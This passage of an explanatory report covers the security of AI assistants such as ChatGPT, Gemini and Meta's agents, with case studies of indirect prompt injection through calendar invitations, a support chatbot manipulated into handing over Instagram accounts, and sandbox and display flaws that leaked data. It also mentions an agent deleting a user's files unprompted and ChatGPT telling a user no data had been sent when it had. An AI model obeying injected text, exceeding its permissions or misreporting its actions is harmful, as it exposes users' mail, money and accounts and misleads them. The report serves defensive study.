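# Security of generative AI products such as ChatGPT and Bard against misuse and attack

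## What these products are made of and what can go wrong

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI are online AI assistants that take a request in ordinary language and answer it with text, images or computer code. The newer ones also carry out tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or booking a trip. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and Google followed in March 2023 with Bard, which it renamed Gemini in 2024. Each product is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, one token at a time, what text is likely to come next. A token is a word or part of a word.

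To secure such a product, a company has to stop customers from using it to hurt other people, for instance by writing fraudulent letters in bulk. It also has to stop outsiders from turning the assistant against the customer or the company. Both tasks depend on how the whole product works, and the model is only one part of it.

### One request, from login to screen

Suppose a tenant looking for a new flat asks an assistant whether the letting agent has written back and whether the flat is still on the market. The tenant first logs in to an account, which determines their subscription, the earlier conversations the service can retrieve, and which of their other accounts it may open. A thief with the password gets all of this without manipulating the AI.

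The software around the model, which engineers call the application, puts the tenant's question into a longer text before sending it to the model. This text begins with instructions that the user never sees. OpenAI (2025) published the layout it uses for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. A "system" message gives the model its identity, the current date, its built-in tools and a level of reasoning effort. A "developer" message adds rules of behaviour and describes any further tools. The user's words come after that, together with any earlier questions and answers from the chat, which the application resends because the model itself keeps nothing between replies.

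Some assistants add notes from memory. Dots, the personal assistants that OpenAI launched in September 2026, learn their owner's preferences and remember past conversations and decisions, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. Memory saves the user from repeating things, but if an attacker plants a false note, it could turn up weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

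To find the agent's reply in the user's mailbox, the assistant needs a connector, which lets it read or act in another of the user's accounts. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), which calls connectors "apps", describes the procedure for business customers. The user logs in on the mail provider's own page and approves a list of permissions. ChatGPT receives a digital key for those permissions but never the password. When the user asks a question, the connector fetches the relevant snippets of mail and the application adds them to the text given to the model. The model can't leak the key because the key is never included in that text.

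A language model can only produce text, so it needs a tool to open a web page or look up a temperature. In OpenAI's example for gpt-oss, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The model writes the name of a weather function and the word "Tokyo", then stops. The application runs the function, adds the result (20 degrees and sunny) to the text, and runs the model again on all of it. A model that takes actions through tools in this way is an agent. An example is an assistant that answers email that arrived overnight. An agent may repeat this loop many times for a single request, and any round can bring in text that neither the user nor the company wrote.

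Some tools run code. If the tenant wants a chart of local rents, the model writes a short program and the application runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the rest of the system. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), the company's coding tool Codex uses a sandbox so that a misled model cannot make harmful changes.

Filters sit at several points along the route. Many are classifiers, which are separate programs or models that label inputs, outputs or a model's internal signals as permitted or not. If a tenant's mailbox contained a malicious message, Gemini might provide no summary or one that leaves out the suspicious part. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes both outcomes.

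The last part of the product is the display, which carries its own risks. The gpt-oss models write their working notes in one channel and their final answer in another, and OpenAI tells developers not to show users the notes because they do not meet the same safety standards as the answer. Displaying the answer can also leak data. A chat window may load an image or preview a link in the background, which sends a web address to a server. In a note on link safety, OpenAI explains that an attacker could try to get private data written into that address and then read it in the server's logs, without the user noticing. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. OpenAI has since built protections against this method.

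### One stream of text

The model receives the tenant's question as part of a single text with at least four writers: the company, the tenant, the letting agent and whoever posted the listing. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this input as "a single continuous stream of tokens". Labels in the stream mark where each part comes from, and companies train their models to give some parts priority over others. For gpt-oss, system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, the model's own output and tool results. OpenAI calls its general rules for deciding which instructions apply the "chain of command".

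However, this ranking is learned behavior, and no separate mechanism enforces it. A sentence from a web page goes through the same calculation as a sentence from the user and can steer the output in the same way.

Older technology had faults of this kind, and engineers repaired them. Telephone networks once carried their control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right note could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, sent commands down a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a command into a form on a website and the database would run it, an attack called SQL injection after the language that databases use. Programmers now prevent it by passing the visitor's text separately from the command,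 so that the database treats the text only as data.

A language model has no such slot. This is the central point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He wrote it because he kept meeting experienced security staff who assumed that the database fix would also work for language models. Inside the model, he writes, there is only ever "next token". He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever remove the weakness completely.

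Ye and colleagues found that a model distinguishes its own reasoning from other text mainly by style, and that the labels have little effect. They trained small classifiers, which they call role probes, to tell from a model's internal signals which label a piece of text carries. The training text was identical under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label itself. The team then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b. The probes gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with a "user" label around the entire conversation.

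The evidence goes beyond one chat about gardening, because the team found the same pattern in other models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Training does help. When Ye and colleagues hid plain commands in a web page, most of the models they tested followed them in 2% of cases or fewer, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. But training only gives models a tendency to ignore such commands, and an attacker can search for wording that gets around it.

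### Misuse, attacks and the words for them

Misuse is use of the product by its own user to cause harm, such as when a swindler asks for a letter in the style of a bank. This can happen without any part of the product malfunctioning. OpenAI (2025) notes in its published rules for its models' behaviour that an assistant might cause harm "by simply following user or developer instructions". An attack is an attempt to make the product work against its user or its maker. Attacks include long-established methods, such as logging in with a stolen password to read someone's conversations.

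A jailbreak is input that gets a model to give help its maker's rules forbid. For example, a swindler who is refused a letter might get it by claiming that it is a prop for a school play. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it in, as when a shopper tells a store's chatbot to forget the store's rules and approve a refund. It is indirect if the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads for its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. When the recruiter's software passes the CV to a model for scoring, the model treats the line as an instruction, even though the applicant never had access to the recruiter's system.

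People in the field define prompt injection differently. Google includes any attempt to elicit an unintended or harmful response, even one that a user types directly, so its definition covers most jailbreaks. OpenAI uses the term only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a source with more authority, and they treat jailbreaking as the broader category. A success rate for "prompt injection" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on.

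The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" get confused because requests for forbidden content and commands in web pages both lead the model to follow the wrong instruction, as OpenAI observes in its work on ranking instructions. A successful jailbreak gives the user what he wanted and harms other people, whereas a successful indirect injection usually harms the user.

### Security and safety

Security is defence against an adversary, a person who wants the harm to happen and will try again after a failure. Safety in the wider sense means avoiding harm from any cause, and plenty of harm involves no adversary. For example, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac although nobody had attacked her. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) includes her case among recent examples of inadvertent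 data loss.

The distinction changes what counts as a small risk. If an agent makes a mistake once in a hundred thousand requests, and the requests arrive at random, most users will never encounter it. But an attacker who discovers which request triggers the mistake can send that request repeatedly.

In practice, safety and security share many safeguards. OpenAI's whitepaper warns administrators about prompt injection and, in the same sentence, about ordinary model errors that could destroy data. Requiring confirmation before data is permanently deleted helps with both problems, as does a sandbox. Misuse also belongs to both fields. It is a safety problem because it harms the public, but it also involves an adversary, such as a scammer who rewords a request after each refusal.

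### From a text box to an assistant that shops

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and Bard, released four months later, both started as text boxes. OpenAI describes the early systems as conversations between a single user and a single AI. An attacker could try to persuade the model to break the company's rules, as users began to do, or go after data that every website has to protect, such as passwords and stored conversations. The model could give a harmful answer, but a person still had to act on it.

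Once assistants began to draw on web pages, strangers could add text to a conversation by putting it on a page the assistant read. Attackers at this stage aimed to change the assistant's answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a listing for a flat contains hidden instructions to recommend that flat, whatever the user had asked for.

Later assistants could also take actions for the user. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, could fill in forms and place orders. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could also connect to a user's Gmail and GitHub accounts, as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested that people ask it to brief them on the meetings in their calendar, or to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. Hidden text could now make the user lose money or expose their private mail. In OpenAI's overnight-email example,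 an attacker's message leads the agent to search the mailbox for bank statements and send them out. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its memory switched off, which the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists among the product's safety measures.

ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with the assistant built in, followed in October 2025. People are already logged in to their bank and work accounts in their browser. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that his biggest complaint about the launch was how little OpenAI had disclosed about its handling of prompt injection. The company's security chief posted a longer explanation soon afterwards, which Willison (2025) went through in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI has since said that hostile text can reach such an agent through attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums or any web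 page, and that a successful attack could in principle forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files in the cloud.

The products of 2026 no longer need the user to be present. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent with its own cloud computer, which keeps working after its owner closes the app, remembers details the owner mentioned once, and can pay for things with a one-time card. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI's Dots agents came out three weeks after Muse, and each also has a cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan and to Europe (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots browse, send email and make purchases through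 any accounts the user lets them access.

Both companies built in checks. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and it can use a password without seeing it. Dots ask before they change a password, install software or permanently delete data. Still, an attacker has more to exploit than in 2022: lasting memory, a means of payment and long periods when nobody is watching. An outsider can even trigger a task. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes scheduled tasks that run when an event occurs, such as updating a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. Anyone who knows the address can send an email. OpenAI puts a warning label on some features that access the network. According to its help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of these features, especially prompt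 injection.

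## Listing the threats and deciding which come first

An assistant that reads mail, spends money and works overnight has more weak points than a company can fix at once, so security teams list and rank the threats before choosing defences. They start by identifying the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting, and then ask who would attack each one, how, and with what result.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) lists the threats to private users of Gemini. The assets at risk include the user's emails and files, the apps Gemini can open, the household devices it controls, and the user's whereabouts and mood. Most of the adversaries are ordinary people, such as a burglar who wants a window open, a boss or spouse who wants to know where someone is, a marketer, or an obsessive fan. They attack through a shared item such as an email, a calendar invitation or a document,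 and need only the victim's email address. Google Calendar can hold back invitations from unknown senders, but that does not stop a spouse or colleague.

The company that runs the assistant needs a longer list because it also has to protect the model and the public. The threats on that list fall into four classes.

| Class of threat | Typical adversary | Typical victim | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
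| Attacks on users through content the model reads | A fraudster who can email the user or post a web page | The user | Private mail, money, deleted files |
| Attacks on accounts and the application | A thief with a stolen password, or a hacker who finds a flaw in the software | The user and the company | Stored conversations, access to connected accounts, computing bills |
| Misuse by customers | A swindler, malware writer or propagandist with an account | People outside the product | Savings, working computers, reliable news |
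| Theft, copying or tampering with the model | A rival company, a foreign intelligence service or an employee | The company, and later the public | The model weights, the value of the research, trust in the model's answers |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run it without the maker's safeguards.

One crime can fall into several classes. A swindler might log in with a stolen password and use the AI to write fraudulent letters at the account owner's expense. Separating the classes still helps because the company learns of the losses in different ways. A user whose mail leaks may complain, but a pensioner who pays a fake invoice will probably never find out that an AI wrote it. A company that ranked threats by complaints would therefore underrate misuse.

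### Three public catalogues

A team can check its list against public catalogues. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most serious risks to software built on language models. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third. The other seven are faulty components from suppliers, poisoned training data, runaway computing costs, misinformation, exposure of hidden instructions, weaknesses in the indexes a model searches, and careless handling of the model's output.

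Earlier editions of OWASP's list relied on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP gave practitioners' votes three-quarters of the weight and a record of real incidents the rest. ReversingLabs quotes Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, as saying that the record contains 7,714 reports, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Prompt injection, the top entry, ranked high in the vote but would not have made the list on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This may be right, but the count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried it or victims never noticed. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top by incident count.

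OWASP's top ten sorts threats by weaknesses in the application, so it barely covers customers who misuse a product that works as designed. Jailbreaks fit under prompt injection, but no heading covers a swindler who gets the model to write a polite letter about an overdue invoice. OWASP also distinguishes models that serve as components from agents, which act on their own, and has published a separate top ten for agents since December 2025, so a team whose assistant sends email needs both lists.

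The American non-profit MITRE arranges its catalogue, ATLAS, by the attacker's progress. A tactic is what the attacker wants at a given stage, such as initial access or exfiltration. A technique is a way of getting it, such as logging in with a valid account. The May 27 version (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a move to monthly releases and a new filter for each technique's maturity, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. A "feasible" technique has worked only in a research setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

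This arrangement helps a team find a step that many attacks share. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent and identified "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on. Blocking one of those should help more than blocking a step that attackers can easily replace. But ATLAS does not rank threats by severity, and it covers attacks on AI systems, not crimes that people commit with them.

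Some of those crimes appear in ATT&CK, MITRE's older, general catalogue of computer intrusions. Its October 2026 release added techniques that use AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Anthropic used an earlier version to classify the behaviour of accounts it had caught misusing its models, and matched 13,873 actions to 482 techniques. It also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. Such scores have the advantage of being based on observed behaviour, but they cover only people who were caught.

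The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates generative AI from predictive AI, such as a program that recognises road signs. It classifies each attack by the stage of the model's life at which it occurs and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index for generative AI has five headings: loss of availability, loss of integrity, loss of privacy, misuse, and attacks through suppliers. Prompt injection appears under four of them. This arrangement suits a researcher who wants to know what an attack can achieve, but it is awkward for a team that wants one entry per threat.

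A stolen password falls outside this field because the thief exploits nothing about machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude failures that involve no adversary, and they do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use. They write less than a page about the security of agents. NIST (2025) planned yearly updates, but the March 2025 edition still seems to be the latest, and it predates ChatGPT agent.

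### Scoring the calendar-invitation attacks on Gemini

How much a threat matters to the users of one product cannot be determined from a general catalogue. Nassi and colleagues assessed this for Gemini by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a standard engineers use to assess cyber threats to cars. They identified assets and adversaries, analysed each threat, rated its risk, and then rated it again assuming better defences.

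This scheme rates an attack's impact on money, daily routine, safety and privacy from negligible to critical, and uses the worst of the four ratings. A loss under $100 is minor and one above $10,000 is critical. A leaked calendar is severe, while leaked emails or live video of the user are critical. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Four scores cover the equipment, expertise, prior knowledge and preparation time that an attack requires. The other two cover how often the opportunity arises and how much the victim has to do. A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a single risk rating.

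In most of the attacks, the researchers sent a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions. The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, which added the title to the text the model reads. In several cases, the researchers instructed the model to wait until the user typed "thanks". Google had designed the assistant so that only its coordinating model could start another agent, such as the one that controls household devices. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the instructions, to the coordinating model.

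In tests on their own accounts, the researchers got Gemini to read out abuse, delete a calendar entry, open a window and switch on a boiler. They also got it to join a Zoom call that showed the user to the attacker, and to send meeting titles to an outside server. One of the 14 scenarios they analysed, disinformation planted in Gemini's long-term memory, came from another researcher's earlier demonstration. Based on attacks they had run, they argued that phishing and a worm that spreads by email were also possible.

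Of the 14 scenarios, four were rated critical: the video call, the open window, the theft of emails and the worm. Two were rated very high, four high, three medium and one low. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% were high or above, although ten out of 14 is 71%. The difference may come from the video call, which they triggered both by invitation and by email. Counting it twice gives 11 out of 15, or 73%.

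The ranking depends almost entirely on impact, because likelihood hardly varied. Nearly every attack used the same method, which required a laptop, a computing graduate's skills, the victim's email address and less than a day's work. Its average likelihood score was 2.5 out of 3, or "very likely". Only phishing scored lower, because the victim has to type in details.

The researchers reported the flaws to Google on February 22, 2025. Google added more confirmation prompts, stricter handling of suspicious links and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks with many variations and that its defences were robust against them.

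Nassi and colleagues' later ratings are much lower, with six medium, four low and four very low. These ratings assume five defences that the researchers proposed, such as isolating agents from one another and comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without the outside text, rather than the fixes Google made. The researchers judged that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised chips, doctoral-level skill in AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months.

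Those assumptions lower the average likelihood to 1.17, which is below the 1.2 upper limit for "unlikely". One more point, for example if an attacker needs weeks instead of months, would raise the average to 1.33 and move all six medium threats back to high.

### A worked example

A simpler version of the method is enough to show how a defence changes the ranking of threats. For an assistant that can read and send email, each threat gets a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 5, and its score is the product of the two. The numbers here are illustrative and not based on measurements.

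| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Score if the user must approve each message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward private mail to an attacker | 4 | 5 | 20 | 10 (likelihood falls to 2) |
| Hidden text makes the assistant send a scam to the user's contacts | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 (likelihood falls to 2) |
| A thief with the user's password reads the mailbox through the assistant | 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
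| Hidden text alters a summary, for instance by changing the account number on a bill | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| A customer has the assistant write and send fraudulent letters | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The company would work first on hidden text that makes the assistant send mail if the assistant could send it without approval. Requiring approval moves the stolen password from third place to first and the altered summary from fourth to second, while the scam sent to contacts drops from second to last. Approval does not stop the thief or the swindler, because they give the approval themselves. It does not protect the summary either, because the assistant sends nothing that would need approval.

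The new ranking depends on how carefully people read before they approve. If they approve out of habit, the likelihood of forwarded mail may fall only to 3, which would give it a score of 15, the same as the stolen password.

### Limits of the scores

Combining likelihood and severity into one rating hides how an event scored on each. In the grid that Nassi and colleagues used, a very likely event with negligible effects and a very unlikely event with critical effects both count as "low". The theft of model weights could be the second kind of event. A company may have no past case from which to estimate its likelihood, and it cannot recall a stolen copy.

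The grid also measures harm to one user at a time. Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can send the same invitation to more people with almost no extra effort. The rating for a single user therefore does not reflect the total loss facing a company with millions of users.

The effort an attack takes also changes. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin the US cybersecurity agency issued on December 1, describes intruders who use AI agents to attack more organisations faster with existing techniques. The bulletin is about break-ins to computer networks, but if agents also shorten the search for a working prompt injection, a likelihood score that assumes months of expert preparation is already too low.

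Threats are hardest to score when attackers adapt to defenses. An attacker who finds that outgoing mail needs approval can switch to an action that doesn't. In the worked example, the likelihood of an altered summary stayed at 4 after the company added approval. In practice it would probably rise, because attackers who can no longer send mail unseen can still change what the user reads.

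## Securing accounts, servers and the application around the model

Much of the work of protecting an AI assistant is the same as securing any online service, such as a bank's website. In the worked example, the stolen password became the top threat once users had to approve outgoing mail, and no improvement to the model would have reduced that threat. Security teams protect the login, keep each customer's data separate, isolate the machines that run code and control what the browser displays. They also have to monitor their suppliers and the apps and browser extensions that outside developers build around the product.

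### Logins and account recovery

Criminals can steal a customer's password without breaching the AI company. In 2023 the security firm Group-IB found that criminals had used malware on users' devices to steal the logins to 101,134 ChatGPT accounts, which they then sold. At that time a stolen login exposed mainly old conversations, but today it may also give access to the owner's email and files through connectors.

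The standard defence is multi-factor authentication, which asks for something besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. OpenAI recommends it to all users in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Multi-factor authentication doesn't help if malware copies the session token, the piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, because the thief then doesn't need to log in. Many services therefore end sessions after a while and let users log out of every device at once.

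The login system can also have flaws. In September 2026 The Hacker News reported that three researchers at the security firm Hacktron had taken over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees. They started from a bug in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, and used a weakness in OpenAI's login system to reach an internal code repository. There they submitted a harmless change as proof and stopped. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to link the flaws and got in within 72 hours. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. OpenAI paid the team $6,500.

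Every login system also needs a way for people who lose their password to regain access, and anyone who controls that process can take over the account. In March 2026 Meta put an AI support assistant in charge of much of the account recovery work on Facebook and Instagram. This assistant was separate from the Meta AI chatbot, as Techlicious points out. Meta said at the time that the new system could prevent account takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of changes, according to an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

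Hackers instead used the assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions began to circulate on the messaging service Telegram on May 31. The hacker requested a password reset for someone else's account, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which the hacker used to set a new password. Hackers briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

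Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, quotes a notice that Meta filed with Maine's attorney general. According to the notice, the attacks began around April 17, well before that weekend, and Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The hackers could read direct messages and see contact details and dates of birth, though Meta said it did not know what they had looked at. Meta disabled the chatbot, removed the code that let it reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots. The hackers said the method failed against accounts with multi-factor authentication.

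The hackers presented the attack as tricking a chatbot, but Meta said in its notice that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code. That code should have rejected the request if the address the person supplied differed from the one on file. Meta's explanation is plausible and points to a specific repair. However, it doesn't rule out a fault in how the assistant was set up, because Meta had connected it to a system that would act on whatever address a stranger gave it. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought the case barely counted as prompt injection, since the hackers had needed no special wording.

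A security boundary is a point where a system decides who may do what, usually with a short piece of code that gives the same answer every time. Paganini argues in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* that an assistant that can change who owns an account becomes part of that boundary. It is a weak part because an attacker can keep rephrasing the request. Human support staff can also be talked into handing over an account, but a trick that works on a chatbot works on every account the chatbot serves.

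The company can still let the assistant take a password reset request and explain the procedure, but the decision has to be made by code that nothing in the conversation can alter. If that code sends reset links only to the address on file, an attacker who completely deceives the model gains nothing. Personal assistants raise a similar problem. Many websites reset passwords by email, so an assistant that can read its owner's mailbox may also be able to read the reset links for the owner's other accounts.

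### Keeping customers apart

ChatGPT serves many people from the same computers, so the application must show each person only their own data. On March 20, 2023, it instead showed some users the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took the service offline.

The cause lay in how OpenAI's servers retrieved account data, not in the language model. OpenAI kept frequently used account data in a cache, a fast temporary store, which its servers reached through a shared pool of connections. A server would send a request down a connection, collect the answer and return the connection to the pool. If the request was cancelled after it had gone out but before the answer came back, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the mismatch produced an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type,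 ChatGPT displayed it as if it belonged to the new user.

The bug, in the open-source library redis-py, had little effect until 1 a.m. that Monday, when a change OpenAI made to its server caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours the bug may also have exposed subscribers' names, email and postal addresses, card types, card expiry dates and the last four digits of their card numbers. OpenAI said this affected 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours, though the figure is often repeated as a share of all Plus subscribers. It believed that the number whose details a stranger saw was "extremely low", because another subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page in that window.

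OpenAI patched the bug and published its explanation the same week. It also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which would catch this kind of mix-up whatever its cause.

An attacker could also exploit a cache on purpose. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* describes a 2023 flaw in which an attacker sent the victim a link to a page containing the victim's login data. The link ended in ".css", the usual ending for a style sheet. Caches store style sheets because they are the same for everyone, so the cache kept a copy of the page, which the attacker could then fetch. OpenAI also fixed this flaw.

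In a more recent case, Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, wrote that ChatGPT had answered him with detailed information that came from neither his account nor his uploads. He reported this through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, and the report received the most serious rating and a $2,000 reward. He suggests that data may have leaked between customers through shared servers or a search system, but he does not establish the cause.

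### Sealing off the machines that run code

ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Each user has a separate container, but at first all the GPTs someone used (custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build) shared that user's container. A GPT built by a stranger could therefore read files the user had uploaded elsewhere, as the blog Embrace The Red showed in *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

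OpenAI also blocks containers from opening connections to the internet, because code that handles private files should not be able to send them anywhere. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the containers could still use the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A lookup travels through a chain of servers to the one responsible for the name, so someone who owns a domain can collect data by getting a program to look up names under that domain that contain the data. jcmunera points out in *ChatGPT's Hidden Exfiltration Channel* that intruders have used this method for well over a decade.

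The attack still required the victim to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps one advertised online as a productivity trick, or to use a GPT with the instructions built in. In Check Point's demonstration, a user gave a "personal doctor" GPT a file of laboratory results, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a GPT sends data to an outside service, but it did not treat a lookup as sending data, so the user saw no request. When the user asked, ChatGPT said the data had not been sent anywhere. The researchers could also use the channel in reverse to run commands inside the container, where the model's safety checks did not apply.

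OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying the fix on February 20, 2026. Check Point does not say when it reported the flaw, so how long OpenAI took to fix it is unknown. The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw.

OpenAI's containers had no internet access, so they got software from an internal server that every container could reach. *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which Check Point Research published on September 8, 2026, reports that containers could attach notes to items stored on this server and read notes written from other customers' containers. Containers could therefore leave messages for each other even though they could not connect directly.

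An attacker could leave instructions in the notes and then get the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to check them. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT fetched mail from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering an ordinary question. The damage depended on what the victim had connected, and without any connectors the attacker could reach only the conversation.

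TechRadar reported that OpenAI had confirmed taking the server out of service, but Check Point warned that other AI platforms might have the same weakness. The published accounts describe a demonstration and mention no thefts from real customers.

### Displaying the answer safely

An answer can contain a graph, an image or a small working web page, and the browser has to run code to display some of these. An attacker who can influence the answer may be able to choose that code. Until the end of March 2025, for example, an attacker could hide code in an image file inside a shared ChatGPT conversation, according to BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG*.

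ChatGPT's Preview feature displays web pages in a frame that belongs to a separate web address. This is a sensible defence because browsers don't let a page from one address read a page from another. The frame worked when researchers at the security firm Parameter tested it in October 2026, but they got around it through an unrelated feature (Goyal, 2026, *Do the Math*).

The researchers put an interactive graph in the same conversation. To draw it, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, an open-source mathematics library that includes an on-screen keyboard. MathLive accepted messages about the keyboard's layout without checking who sent them. The page in the Preview frame could not read the main ChatGPT page, but it could send MathLive a "layout" that contained web code. MathLive inserted this code into the main page, where the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT. ChatGPT restricts which sites may supply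 scripts, but the permitted sites included YouTube, and the researchers used that permission to run their own script.

Anyone who opened the shared conversation while logged in could be a victim. The researchers' code listed the victim's conversations, opened one that the victim had never shared and sent part of it to an outside server. Goyal calls this taking over the account. The code did not obtain the password, but it could do what the victim could do on the site. In the most reliable version, the victim also had to click the Preview button. The researchers later made the preview open by itself, which worked in all three reported attempts on a separate account.

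Parameter reported the flaw on October 18, and OpenAI fixed it on October 26. In between, OpenAI reproduced the attack and raised the flaw's severity rating to the highest category, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). Parameter tested the attack only between separate accounts and reported no use against real people. OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considered "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. In November, the same preview feature was found to have another flaw, since patched, that bypassed ChatGPT's restrictive Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

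### Suppliers

Redis-py, Discourse and MathLive all came from outside OpenAI. A company can inspect and patch software that it runs itself, but it has less control when a supplier keeps customers' data on the supplier's own computers.

OpenAI used the firm Mixpanel to measure activity on platform.openai.com, the website for developers who build on its models. In November 2025 hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). They exported a file with names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers and browser details. The file contained no conversations, passwords or payment details.

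Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 8 or 9 and gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on November 25. For more than two weeks, criminals had the data and OpenAI could not tell customers who was affected. OpenAI announced the breach the next day, November 26, warned people to expect convincing phishing messages, stopped using Mixpanel and said it would demand more of its other suppliers. It originally wrote that the breach affected users of its developer service. On December 19 it added that the stolen data also covered some ChatGPT users, including people who had asked the help centre for support, and said it had notified them along with the others.

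OpenAI correctly said that nobody had broken into its own systems, but this made little difference to customers whose email addresses were in the file. Giving a supplier less data limits what it can lose, and measuring how people use a website seldom requires their names.

### Impostor apps and browser extensions

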